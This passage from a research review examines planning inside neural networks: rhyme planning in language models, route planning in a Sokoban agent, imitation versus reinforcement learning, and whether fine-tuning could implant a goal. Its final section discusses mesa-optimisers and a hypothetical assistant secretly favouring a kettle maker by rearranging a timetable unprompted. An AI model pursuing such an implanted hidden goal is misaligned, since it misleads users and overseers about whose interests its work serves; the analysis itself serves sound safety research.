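They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight, Haiku had originally written a line ending in "peaceful night", but with "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, but its earlier words lead up to "green".

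The 70% measures how often Haiku ended the line with the inserted word, not how often it plans without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not plan in the other poems, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

The example also doesn't demonstrate search. Haiku represents two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at once, and suppressing one leads it to use the other. But search requires evaluating where each word leads, and the experiment doesn't show that Haiku works out a line for each before choosing. It may simply use whichever word is more strongly active.

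### Steering the rhyme in 23 open models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on Haiku, and a cross-layer transcoder is expensive to train even for a modest open model. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They had 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ain". To move a model from family A to family B, they calculated

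v = 1.5 · (x̄_B − x̄_A)

Here x̄_A and x̄_B are the model's average activations at the end of 85 first lines from each family. The researchers added v at a single token, either the last word of a new first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line. Adding v at the last word made all but two of the models hit the new rhyme about as often as they normally hit the original one. Those two were among the weakest at rhyming.

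This alone doesn't demonstrate a plan. Changing the activations at the first line's last word may only change how the model represents that line's ending. A model that didn't use the rhyme until the end of the second line, by attending to that word only then, would also switch to the new rhyme.

Maar and colleagues therefore tested whether the words before the rhyme lead towards it. They removed the first line and the last word of each second line, so that nothing indicated a rhyme, and had the model fill in the missing word. If a line leads towards a rhyme in "-ick", the model should choose a word with that rhyme more often than it does at the end of other lines. Every model did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines led to the original one.

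Without steering, Gemma2 9B completed a couplet about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the rhyme "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines differ from the third word onwards.

The team found a similar effect outside poetry. They steered models towards one of two possible answers to a question, such as "heart" instead of "eye". This changed the answer and shifted the article before it from "an" to "a". All 23 models showed the shift, including those with about a billion parameters.

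In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry much of the rhyme information. In one couplet, the model would normally continue a line with "every trick", but steering turns it towards "sun and rain". The first token of "sun and rain" normally scores 2.6 below that of "every trick", and steering puts it 5.48 above. In the unsteered model, replacing only the two heads' outputs with their values under steering put it 4.61 above. The two heads thus account for (4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6), or 89%, of the change in this couplet, and for 59% to 93% in three others.

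Throughout the second line, these heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break. But they significantly affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end. They contribute little to question answering, which relies on other heads.

### Qwen-3 fetches the rhyme near the end

Hanna and Ameisen applied feature graphs like those for Haiku to the Qwen-3 family. They began with a plan that spans only two words. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Accuracy on the "an" cases improved steadily with size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model exceeded 80%.

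Its graphs contain features for "accountant" that feed into features for writing "an". Deleting the "accountant" features made "an" less probable where the models had been right, and amplifying them fivefold made it more probable where they had been wrong. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", presumably because "a" is the default. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models also have some of these features, so the ability seems to develop gradually.

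This success did not extend far into poetry. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme. The graphs for successful couplets showed a different procedure from Haiku's. In one couplet, the first line ends in "stayed" and the second in "laid". The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line become active and direct the model's attention back to the end of the first line. The model picks up the sound "-ayed" from there, and that sound stays active until the model writes "laid".

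The researchers amplified the features that indicate a line is about to end, and did so early in the second line. All the models except the smallest then produced a rhyme more than two words sooner than usual. This supports the idea that approaching the end of the line triggers the model to retrieve the rhyme.

The researchers also suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and inserted those of another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. To see whether the middle of the line had adapted, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, then asked the model to finish each while still steering it. If the steered line prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have reached that rhyme more often from it than from the original. It reached the rhyme equally often from both, so they conclude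 that there is little backward planning, meaning that the target hardly shapes the words before it.

There are exceptions over short distances. In a few couplets, the 14-billion-parameter model had a feature for the word "night" before it wrote "in the night". Adding such features to children's stories sometimes made larger models write a whole phrase that suited the word. The researchers regard these as possible plans for a phrase rather than a complete line.

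### One model that relies on the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where models store the rhyme information and whether they use it there. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Linear probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word, which came eight tokens later on average, far better than similar probes predicted the eighth token ahead in ordinary text. In the largest model of each family, the probes predicted the word clearly better from the line break than from the next position.

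They then used activation patching. In one pair of prompts, the first line ends in "fright" or in "fear". If the model relies on information at the line break, copying the activations there from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt should produce a line that rhymes with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they copied every layer at one position:

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
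|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

All the models depend on the last word, but only Gemma-3-27B also depends on the line break. Probing alone would have suggested that the largest Qwen and Llama models used the line break too. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar mismatch in prose. Probes could often predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story, but replacing the probed activations made the model switch to the intended animal less than 10% of the time.

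In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Before that, patching the last word is highly effective and patching the line break is not. The effect of patching the line break then rises and peaks at layer 33, where replacing that one layer's activations switches the rhyme in 63% of cases.

Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 make this transfer. Replacing the output of the top three had almost no effect, while replacing all five switched the rhyme 46% of the time. In a stricter test, the researchers changed only what the heads had copied from the last word. This switched the rhyme 57% of the time, which is about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

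The test used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions each, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%, rather than the 63% observed. The prompts also included the first three words of the second line, and the test counted only the final rhyme. It therefore shows that Gemma-3-27B stores a rhyme at the line break and uses it later, but not that the stored rhyme affects the words in between. However, Maar and colleagues found that steering the same model at the line break did affect the rest of the line.

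### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the researchers tested different models. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2, so their single positive case agrees with the earlier result. Size alone can't explain the pattern, because a 9-billion-parameter Gemma relies on the line break and a 70-billion-parameter Llama doesn't. Tokenization alone can't explain it either. Gemma's tokenizer separates the comma from the line break, whereas Qwen's and Llama's combine them, but the smaller Gemma3 models also separate them and don't rely on the line break.

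The meaning of a result also depends on where researchers intervene. The last word of the first line sets the rhyme, and a model can look back at it at any later point, so a model that depends on that word could be planning or improvising. The line break contains no rhyme of its own, so a model that relies on it for the rhyme must have stored the information there before writing the second line. A negative result at the line break doesn't rule out planning, because a model may plan without using that position.

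The conflict over Qwen-3 is the hardest to resolve. Maar and colleagues count it among the models that plan backwards, but Hanna and Ameisen mostly do not. Their tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues remove the first line and all steering, so only the remaining words can suggest the rhyme, and they count even a slight tendency toward that rhyme if it exceeds chance. Hanna and Ameisen keep steering the model while they compare the two lines. If that steering is strong enough to produce the new rhyme from almost any beginning, their test could miss a modest contribution from the words in between.

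A model could also pass Maar and colleagues' test if its plan formed late. Suppose it chooses "night" halfway through a line and then writes "in the". Someone who sees the line without its last word may well guess "night", although the model had no plan when it began the line. Late planning fits both the phrase-length plans in Qwen-3 and the late influence of the two heads in Gemma2 9B. On this reading, most of the open models prepare for a rhyme over a few words, while Haiku sometimes plans a whole line.

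Haiku's features at the line break represent particular words, whereas the features that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3 mostly represent a sound. A model that knows only that a line must end in "-ight" could still end it with "light", "fight" or "kite", so it has to choose one of these words before it can build a comparison or a scene around it.

### Which models learned only from text

A result says most about imitation if the model is a base model, one that has only learned to predict text. Instruction tuning then turns it into an assistant, often by combining imitation of example answers with reinforcement learning. The studies differ widely in this respect:

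| Study | Models | Training after next-word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-2 design, Pythia | None |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Further training as an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning |
| Maar and colleagues | Gemma2, Gemma3, Qwen3, Llama 3 | Base and instruction-tuned versions of each model, except Qwen3 32B (tuned only) |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 | Instruction tuning, in the main experiments |
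| Ma and Rui | Qwen3, Gemma-3, Llama-3 | Not stated |

Haiku is the clearest example of a planned word shaping a whole line, but it can't show that next-word prediction alone produced this ability. Maar and colleagues' base models are better evidence of that. Steering changed the article before the answer in all of them, and the base versions of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B responded to steering at the line break, as the tuned versions did. Learning to predict text is therefore enough for a model to store a coming rhyme or answer and adapt some of the words before it.

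Models given further training generally rhymed more reliably than their base versions and scored higher on the planning measures. Maar and colleagues suggest that typical post-training may improve planning, but comparing the finished models doesn't show whether training on example answers or on rewards made the difference.

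## Imitation and reinforcement learning compared

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from the results of its own choices, including bad ones, which a record of good moves doesn't contain. Networks trained this way on Sokoban are a useful starting point for examining how this affects internal planning. In this puzzle, a player walks around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network without showing it any solutions. It gained 1 point for each box it put on a target and 10 for finishing, and lost 0.1 for every step.

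### A plan stored square by square

Bush and colleagues looked for the network's plan one square at a time. They trained linear probes to predict, from the 32 numbers a layer stores for a square, the direction from which the player would next step onto that square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, and adding the neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to store each part of the plan at the square it concerns. Together, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets.

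These plans reach far ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes correctly 50 steps in advance, whereas probes on Leela could barely identify the seventh move. But long plans are more useful in Sokoban than in chess, because Sokoban has no opponent whose replies could upset them.

To test whether behaviour depends on the plan, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route and the appropriate movement direction at the start of the long one. When they made these edits in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases for the player and 80.6% for the box. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. They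 repeated the "never" edit at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that a single edit would produce a lasting plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues' box edits succeeded 49% of the time on difficult standard levels, or 82.5% if an edit counts as successful when any of the three alternative directions works. Many of the failed edits would have trapped a box against a wall.

### Walking in circles to gain time

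Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps before acting, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. Over those rounds, the plan decoded with probes increasingly matched the network's eventual actions. During training, the network began to benefit from extra time around when probes could reliably decode its plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined levels that the network solves only with six extra thinking steps. Without them, it pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the others. The network also sometimes gains time on its own by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Most circles begin within the first five steps of a level, and six thinking steps at the start eliminate about 75% of these. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same amount of thinking time, the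 network made the same moves as it had after the circle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

A network trained to imitate shortest solutions would have no examples of this circling to copy, since those solutions contain none. Reinforcement learning could produce the habit because it helps this particular network, which needs more computation than one step allows.

### Choosing between two routes

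In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network compares plans. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) revises that finding and traces the plan through the network's weights. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. A "box right" channel, for example, is active on squares from which the network will push a box to the right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 of the plan channels, chosen at random, cut it by 41.3%.

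The network builds a route as follows:

1. It activates a few squares next to each box and target.
2. It extends these stretches a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prefers straight lines to turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it, so that another can form.
4. Where two routes leave the same box, the channels for the two directions suppress each other until only the more active one remains.

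The researchers demonstrated the last step in a level with two equally good routes, one down and then right, the other right and then down. Both were active at first, and the slightly stronger one took over within two steps. When the researchers removed the weights through which the two channels suppress each other, both routes stayed active. They found the same mechanism in four other networks trained from different random starting weights.

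This comes close to search as defined earlier, since the network represents two continuations at once and selects the stronger one. But its evaluation is crude. A route's strength depends on whether it is blocked and whether it connects a box to a target, but not directly on its length, even though every step lowers the score. Shorter routes usually win because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes. They call the network a "mesa-optimiser", meaning a learned system that pursues goals by internal reasoning, which is relevant to the later question of hidden goals.

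No study of a chess or language network trained to imitate has produced evidence as complete. The chess network Leela, which was trained on a mix of imitation and game results, represents parts of two possible continuations, but nobody has found a mechanism that would compare them. Brinkmann and colleagues explained in similar detail how a transformer finds a path by climbing a tree, but each problem in its task has only one route to the goal.

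The difference may come from the Sokoban network's architecture rather than from reward. The network has only 1.29 million parameters, its memory is laid out like the board, and it applies the same weights repeatedly, all of which make a plan easier for the network to build and for researchers to find. Isolating the effect of reward would require training the same network to copy a solver's moves and then looking for the same channels, which neither team did.

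### How small errors add up

A network that copies an expert learns what to do in the situations the expert reached. If it makes a mistake, it may enter a situation that the training data doesn't cover, where it is more likely to make another. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) describes this as the reason imitation suffers from compounding errors.

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their result for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. If the network has a probability ε of choosing a different action, and the task has H steps worth at most one point each, then its expected loss compared with the expert is at most of the order of

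min(H, εH²)

The square arises because a longer task offers more chances to make a mistake and also leaves more steps for that mistake to spoil. Suppose the error rate is 1% at every step until the first mistake, and the network earns nothing from that step on. By step t, it has made a mistake with probability 1 − 0.99ᵗ, so its expected loss is the sum of these probabilities over all H steps. The table compares this with milder cases:

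| Expected loss, in points | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Each mistake costs one point | 0.1 | 1 |
| Each mistake costs at most three points | Up to 0.3 | Up to 3 |
| The first mistake spoils everything after it | 0.53 | 37.2 |
| Ross and Bagnell's bound | 1 | 100 |

When a mistake spoils the rest of the task, the network loses about 70 times as much reward on a task ten times as long. The bound for 100 steps does not rule out losing all of the reward.

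The first two rows assume that the error rate stays at 1% even after a mistake. Correction data can help keep it there. Researchers let the network act, ask the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and add the answers to the training data. If the error rate in those situations is also ε, the network makes εH mistakes on average. If each mistake loses at most u points when the expert takes over afterwards, the total loss is at most uεH, which is proportional to the number of steps. But if a mistake can't be undone, such as pushing a box into a corner, u may be as large as H, and the bound is εH² again. Consistent with this, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that access to an expert during training can't improve on plain imitation in the worst case.

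The worst case may be far from typical. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that a single demonstration is enough to learn the task perfectly in Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example. The quadratic bound therefore describes how much damage a given error rate can do, but doesn't determine how many demonstrations a network needs. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that correction data has helped in many experiments, but suggest that the benefit may have causes other than the length of the task.

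According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Foster and colleagues showed that changing the loss can remove the penalty for longer tasks when actions are discrete, such as chess moves or words. But in continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, errors can grow exponentially, and changing the learning procedure alone cannot prevent this.

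The coverage of the training data can matter a great deal. The Othello network trained on random games coped with detours far better than the one trained on championship games, probably because its data covered more positions. A network that can plan from any position should also recover from its mistakes more easily, because it can work out a new route from wherever it ends up.

### Learning to experiment from demonstrations

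Imitation can also teach a network how to find things out. Suppose a room has five levers, one of which opens the door, and the right lever changes every time. A demonstrator tries the levers in turn and then uses the one that works. A network that copies this whole procedure can open the door even when the right lever is one that never worked in training. Copying only the final choice would teach it nothing useful, since that choice is different each time.

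*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) presents evidence that networks can learn active causal strategies without acting during training, provided they can act when tested. Explanations in the training data helped. The researchers expect that networks fine-tuned through their own actions will generally develop more robust strategies. They leave open whether purely passive learning would work outside their simplified settings.

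Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained transformers across many tasks to predict the best action from a record of earlier actions and their results. The trained network improves within a new task as this record grows, without changes to its weights. Its input includes rewards, but its only training labels are the best actions.

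A choice between two slot machines shows why such a network would explore. Suppose machine A was better in 70% of the training tasks with a certain record of wins and losses, and machine B was better in the other 30%. The network minimizes its loss by giving A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. If it picks machines with these probabilities, it will sometimes try B, and the results will show more clearly which machine is better. The network explores because it is uncertain which machine is better, although nothing in its training rewarded exploration.

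Lee and colleagues report that their network explores when it can gather new results and acts cautiously when it has only a fixed record. They also prove that it can learn faster than the algorithms that produced its training records. However, whoever prepares the data must know the best action in every training task. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) shows theoretically that supervised training can find known reinforcement learning algorithms if there are enough examples for the size of the network. More examples are needed when the expert behaves very differently from the algorithm that collected the data.

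### Cards and street directions

Researchers studying language models usually compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers after its initial training on text. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on two tasks using Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images.

In the card game, the model has to make 24 from four cards, using each exactly once. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Other tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the routes from New York to other cities. Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model:

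| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation in text, new direction words | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation with images, new direction words | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Cards in another colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Navigation in other cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

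Reinforcement learning improved every score and fine-tuning lowered every one, but the gains on the new card values were small. They also depended on the model revising its answer after feedback from a checking program. In the text version, reinforcement learning added 0.48 percentage points with one round of checking and 5.99 with ten.

Reinforcement learning also failed without initial fine-tuning, because the model wrote rambling answers that earned no useful reward. After too much fine-tuning, reinforcement learning could not restore the model's performance on new rules. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which performance on unfamiliar problems rose early in fine-tuning, mainly because the model got better at arithmetic, and later fell. Reinforcement learning recovered part of the loss, but only when it started from a certain range of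 intermediate versions of the model. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites evidence that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helps mainly when the original model is weak.

### The same puzzle with different instructions

A fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model kept using the old direction words. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on Sokoban in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They fine-tuned models on 3,981 moves from one-box puzzles on a 6-by-6 grid, always with the same instructions. When new instructions renamed the moves, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the models solved no puzzles. But when the game still accepted "up", "down", "left" and "right" despite the new instructions, the Qwen model solved 93% of them. It had learned to solve the puzzles and to ignore the instructions, which had never varied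 in training.

The researchers then varied the names of the moves during training and, separately, added written reasoning to the examples. Their results for the Qwen model were:

| Training | Ordinary puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Moves only, varied names | 91% | 89% | 9% |
| Written reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
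| Written reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief fine-tuning | 90% | 69% | 10% |

Varying the names solved the problem with the instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles. Written reasoning did, perhaps because it lets the model spread its calculation over many forward passes. The improvement is therefore evidence of planning in text, but not necessarily of better planning within a single pass. In the card game, fine-tuning on varied rules and written reasoning also beat reinforcement learning on most tests, though the Llama model solved more five-card problems after reinforcement learning (37% compared with 23%).

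The comparison is a poor test of what learning from consequences adds, for two reasons. First, the written reasoning came from a model that Lin, Sang and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and they kept only its correct answers, so imitation benefited from earlier rewards. Second, in Sokoban they rewarded moves that matched an expert's, so the model trained on that reward was not learning from the consequences of its moves. The result does show that fixed instructions can make imitation look worse than it is.

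*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) raises a related objection to the earlier comparisons. Chu and colleagues' fine-tuning data contained no long written reasoning, and another influential study trained only briefly. Many comparisons also measured whether a model kept its old abilities rather than whether it acquired new ones. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) still finds that reinforcement learning generalizes better in models that handle images, but tries to close the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data.

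### Giving imitation as many attempts

Reinforcement learning usually generates several answers to each question, while fine-tuning often uses one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct answer per question improved mathematics as much as reinforcement learning did, but improved the other tasks less.

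Part of that shortfall may come from how the model formatted its answers rather than from its reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the model scored 45.7 after reinforcement learning and only 1.1 after fine-tuning on answers from a larger model. Guessing would score far more than 1.1, so the fine-tuned model probably often failed to give its answer in the expected form.

Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, brought the general score close to the one reinforcement learning achieved. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number of attempts made during reinforcement learning, closed the remaining gap. The researchers suggest that incorrect answers still contain useful intermediate steps.

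They also used a language model to label the solution methods in the data and found 138, many of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often in other tasks. A simplified mathematical model, in which each question has K valid methods, shows why this could matter. Reinforcement learning rewards all K methods equally, so the network learns to use them all, whereas imitation trains the network on examples that may almost all use the same method. In this model, imitation provably generalises to methods that make up at least 1/log K of the examples, but its accuracy is at most one half for methods that make up no more than 1/K. If K is 100, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%.

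The best fine-tuned model scored higher on the general tasks than the one trained by reinforcement learning. However, 90% of the fine-tuned model's training answers came from the model that Hou and colleagues had already trained with rewards, and the other 10% came from the larger model. The experiment shows that imitation can pass on methods found by reinforcement learning, and even improve on them slightly, but it doesn't show that imitation would have found those methods from ordinary human solutions.

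## Whether supervised data alone could produce flexible pursuit of an implanted goal

Each network described so far got its goal from its task or prompt. Chess has a fixed aim, a path-finding task specifies the destination, and the first line of a couplet sets the rhyme. An implanted goal is one that someone deliberately trains into a model, which must then apply it in tasks whose instructions don't mention it.

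The claim that supervised data alone could produce flexible pursuit of an implanted goal has a strict version and a weaker one. In the strict version, imitation teaches the model everything, including how to plan. In the weaker version, imitation only adds the goal to a model that can already plan, however it learned to. The main experiments on implanted goals test the weaker version, because they start from models already trained as assistants.

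### The same answers from a habit and from a goal

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant to favour Brightwell, a fictional kettle maker. In the training examples, users ask which kettle to buy and the assistant recommends Brightwell's. The assistant may learn a habit of naming Brightwell whenever someone asks about kettles. Or it may learn to try to increase Brightwell's sales, with recommendations as one means among others. Both would produce the answers in the training examples, so both have the same training loss.

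Now suppose the assistant has to draw up the timetable for a trade fair and isn't asked to recommend anything. Most visitors come at noon. Brightwell's demonstration needs the only hall with a power supply, but another firm's talk, which doesn't need power, is scheduled there at noon. An assistant that had learned only the habit of recommending Brightwell would produce an ordinary timetable. One that pursued Brightwell's sales would move the other talk and give Brightwell the noon slot, even though no example had shown it how to use a timetable this way.

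One timetable that favours Brightwell wouldn't show that the assistant is pursuing Brightwell's sales, since it might have learned a broader habit, such as giving Brightwell the best of whatever is available. A stronger test changes which action serves the goal. For example, if Brightwell has run out of kettles for the month, recommending them no longer raises its sales. An assistant acting from habit would keep recommending them, while one pursuing sales would have a reason to stop.

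Flexible pursuit of a goal has three requirements, and a model could meet any two without the third:

| Requirement | What it involves at the fair | What happens if only this is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An ability to plan | Working out that the other talk has to move first | The assistant favours the noon slot but doesn't find the swap that frees it |
| A stable representation of the goal | Representing Brightwell's sales here as it does in conversations about kettles, and keeping that representation through further training | The assistant favours Brightwell in some tasks and treats it like any other firm in the rest |
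| A link from the goal to the plan | Choosing between timetables by their effect on Brightwell's sales | The assistant can plan a timetable and can state the goal, but the goal doesn't affect the timetable |

Leela's overridden solutions resemble the last case, since the network represents a winning line but plays something else. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) also separates ability from goal-directedness. It infers a model's abilities from its performance on subtasks, then measures whether the model uses them for a larger goal. If the assistant can identify the busiest hour and swap two talks when asked, but leaves Brightwell in an empty hall, it has failed to use abilities it already has. Greater ability doesn't ensure that a model will use it for the goal either. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that training agents only to be more capable did not make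 them better at protecting the interests of the person they act for.

### A new target for an existing planner

Supervised data alone might produce flexible pursuit of an implanted goal, because some networks can already plan towards different targets. Brinkmann and colleagues' network finds a path through a tree to whichever goal is given in its input, and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote towards "green" when researchers inserted that word as the target. If a pretrained model has a similar mechanism for pursuing goals in general, fine-tuning would only need to supply the goal.

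*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains why training might build such machinery. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. The paper also distinguishes the objective a system uses internally from the one its behaviour appears to serve. An assistant with only the kettle habit appears to serve the objective of increasing Brightwell's sales, but no such objective guides its answers.

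Their main argument concerns variety. Training can tune a separate response to each situation, or it can build a search that finds a response when the situation arises. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of behaviours still under consideration. Building a search that contributes x bits in any situation uses up f(x) of them. Training spreads the rest over N situations that each need a different response, so each situation gets

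(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Training should favour the x that makes this sum largest. To illustrate, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be x². With 10 situations, the best x is 5, and the search supplies 5 of the 102.5 bits. With 40 situations, the best x is 20, and the search supplies 20 of the 35. Search therefore matters more as situations become more varied, although Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications.

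They also argue that a preference for simple solutions can favour search, because a procedure for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of turns for one long maze. They add that predicting people may require reasoning about how people choose means to ends, and that a network could reuse this reasoning to choose its own outputs. This argument applies directly to language models, because they learn to predict text written mostly by people.

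The earlier cases support this argument in part. Small transformers trained on varied graphs learned to work out which nodes each branch could reach. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that training improves a network in small steps, so it may never find a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. That could explain why training failed more often on larger graphs. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that a simple reinforcement learner that played chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The transformers trained on Stockfish's evaluations play well, but nobody has tested whether they search internally.

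Even a network that searches might not have a coherent goal. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce one, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

### Goals stated in the prompt

When the prompt states the goal, researchers don't have to implant it and can examine the other requirements more easily. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a marked square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first and reached the goal in all 100 runs. It could therefore adopt a subgoal that served the main one.

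Probes decoded an approximate map of the grid from the model's activations. Their estimate of the goal's position was off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, so some apparent failures to pursue the goal may have come from an inaccurate map. Another probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

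When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, which now had no use, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An association from training can therefore compete with a goal stated outright in the prompt.

The researchers also couldn't show that the information the probes read directs the model's moves. Patching single layers at the tokens where the probes had worked had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers patched all layers at once, at the tokens describing the grid or those just before the answer. An implanted goal would be harder to trace because the prompt wouldn't state a goal that researchers could alter.

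### What the examples leave open

The first argument against supervised data being enough is that the imitation loss doesn't depend on whether Brightwell sells a kettle. If the examples include a sales pitch that puts customers off, the model learns it as readily as a good one, whereas a reward for sales would favour the pitches that work.

The examples also fit more than one goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it is tested with doors of another colour, such as blue. The Brightwell examples would also fit an aim of raising sales, getting the name mentioned or pleasing the developer. More varied examples can rule out some of these. Training with reward doesn't automatically solve the problem either, since two goals that lead to the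 same behaviour in training earn the same reward.

The habit may also be easier to learn than the goal. A rule that connects kettles with Brightwell reduces the loss immediately, and once the model fits the examples, further training does little to teach it anything deeper. The copying shortcut in the star graphs had a similar effect. An assistant that has only copied a tactic may also be unable to recover when its own mistake takes it outside the examples, which is how imitation errors compound.

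Another objection is that the model may be playing a role instead of having a goal of its own. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes the underlying model, or simulator, from the characters it can produce. Because it learned from text about all kinds of people, the simulator can generate many characters with conflicting goals. On this view, fine-tuning makes one character, perhaps a devoted Brightwell employee, more likely to appear, but another conversation might bring out a character with no interest in kettles.

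This casts doubt mainly on the stability of the goal. To play a devoted employee well, a model would have to predict what such a person would do at the trade fair, which might include swapping the two talks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* concedes that once a model can affect the world, for example by sending email, the distinction between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot". The distinction still matters for prediction, because a role may last for only one conversation, whereas a stable goal should reappear in the next.

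### Broad changes from narrow training

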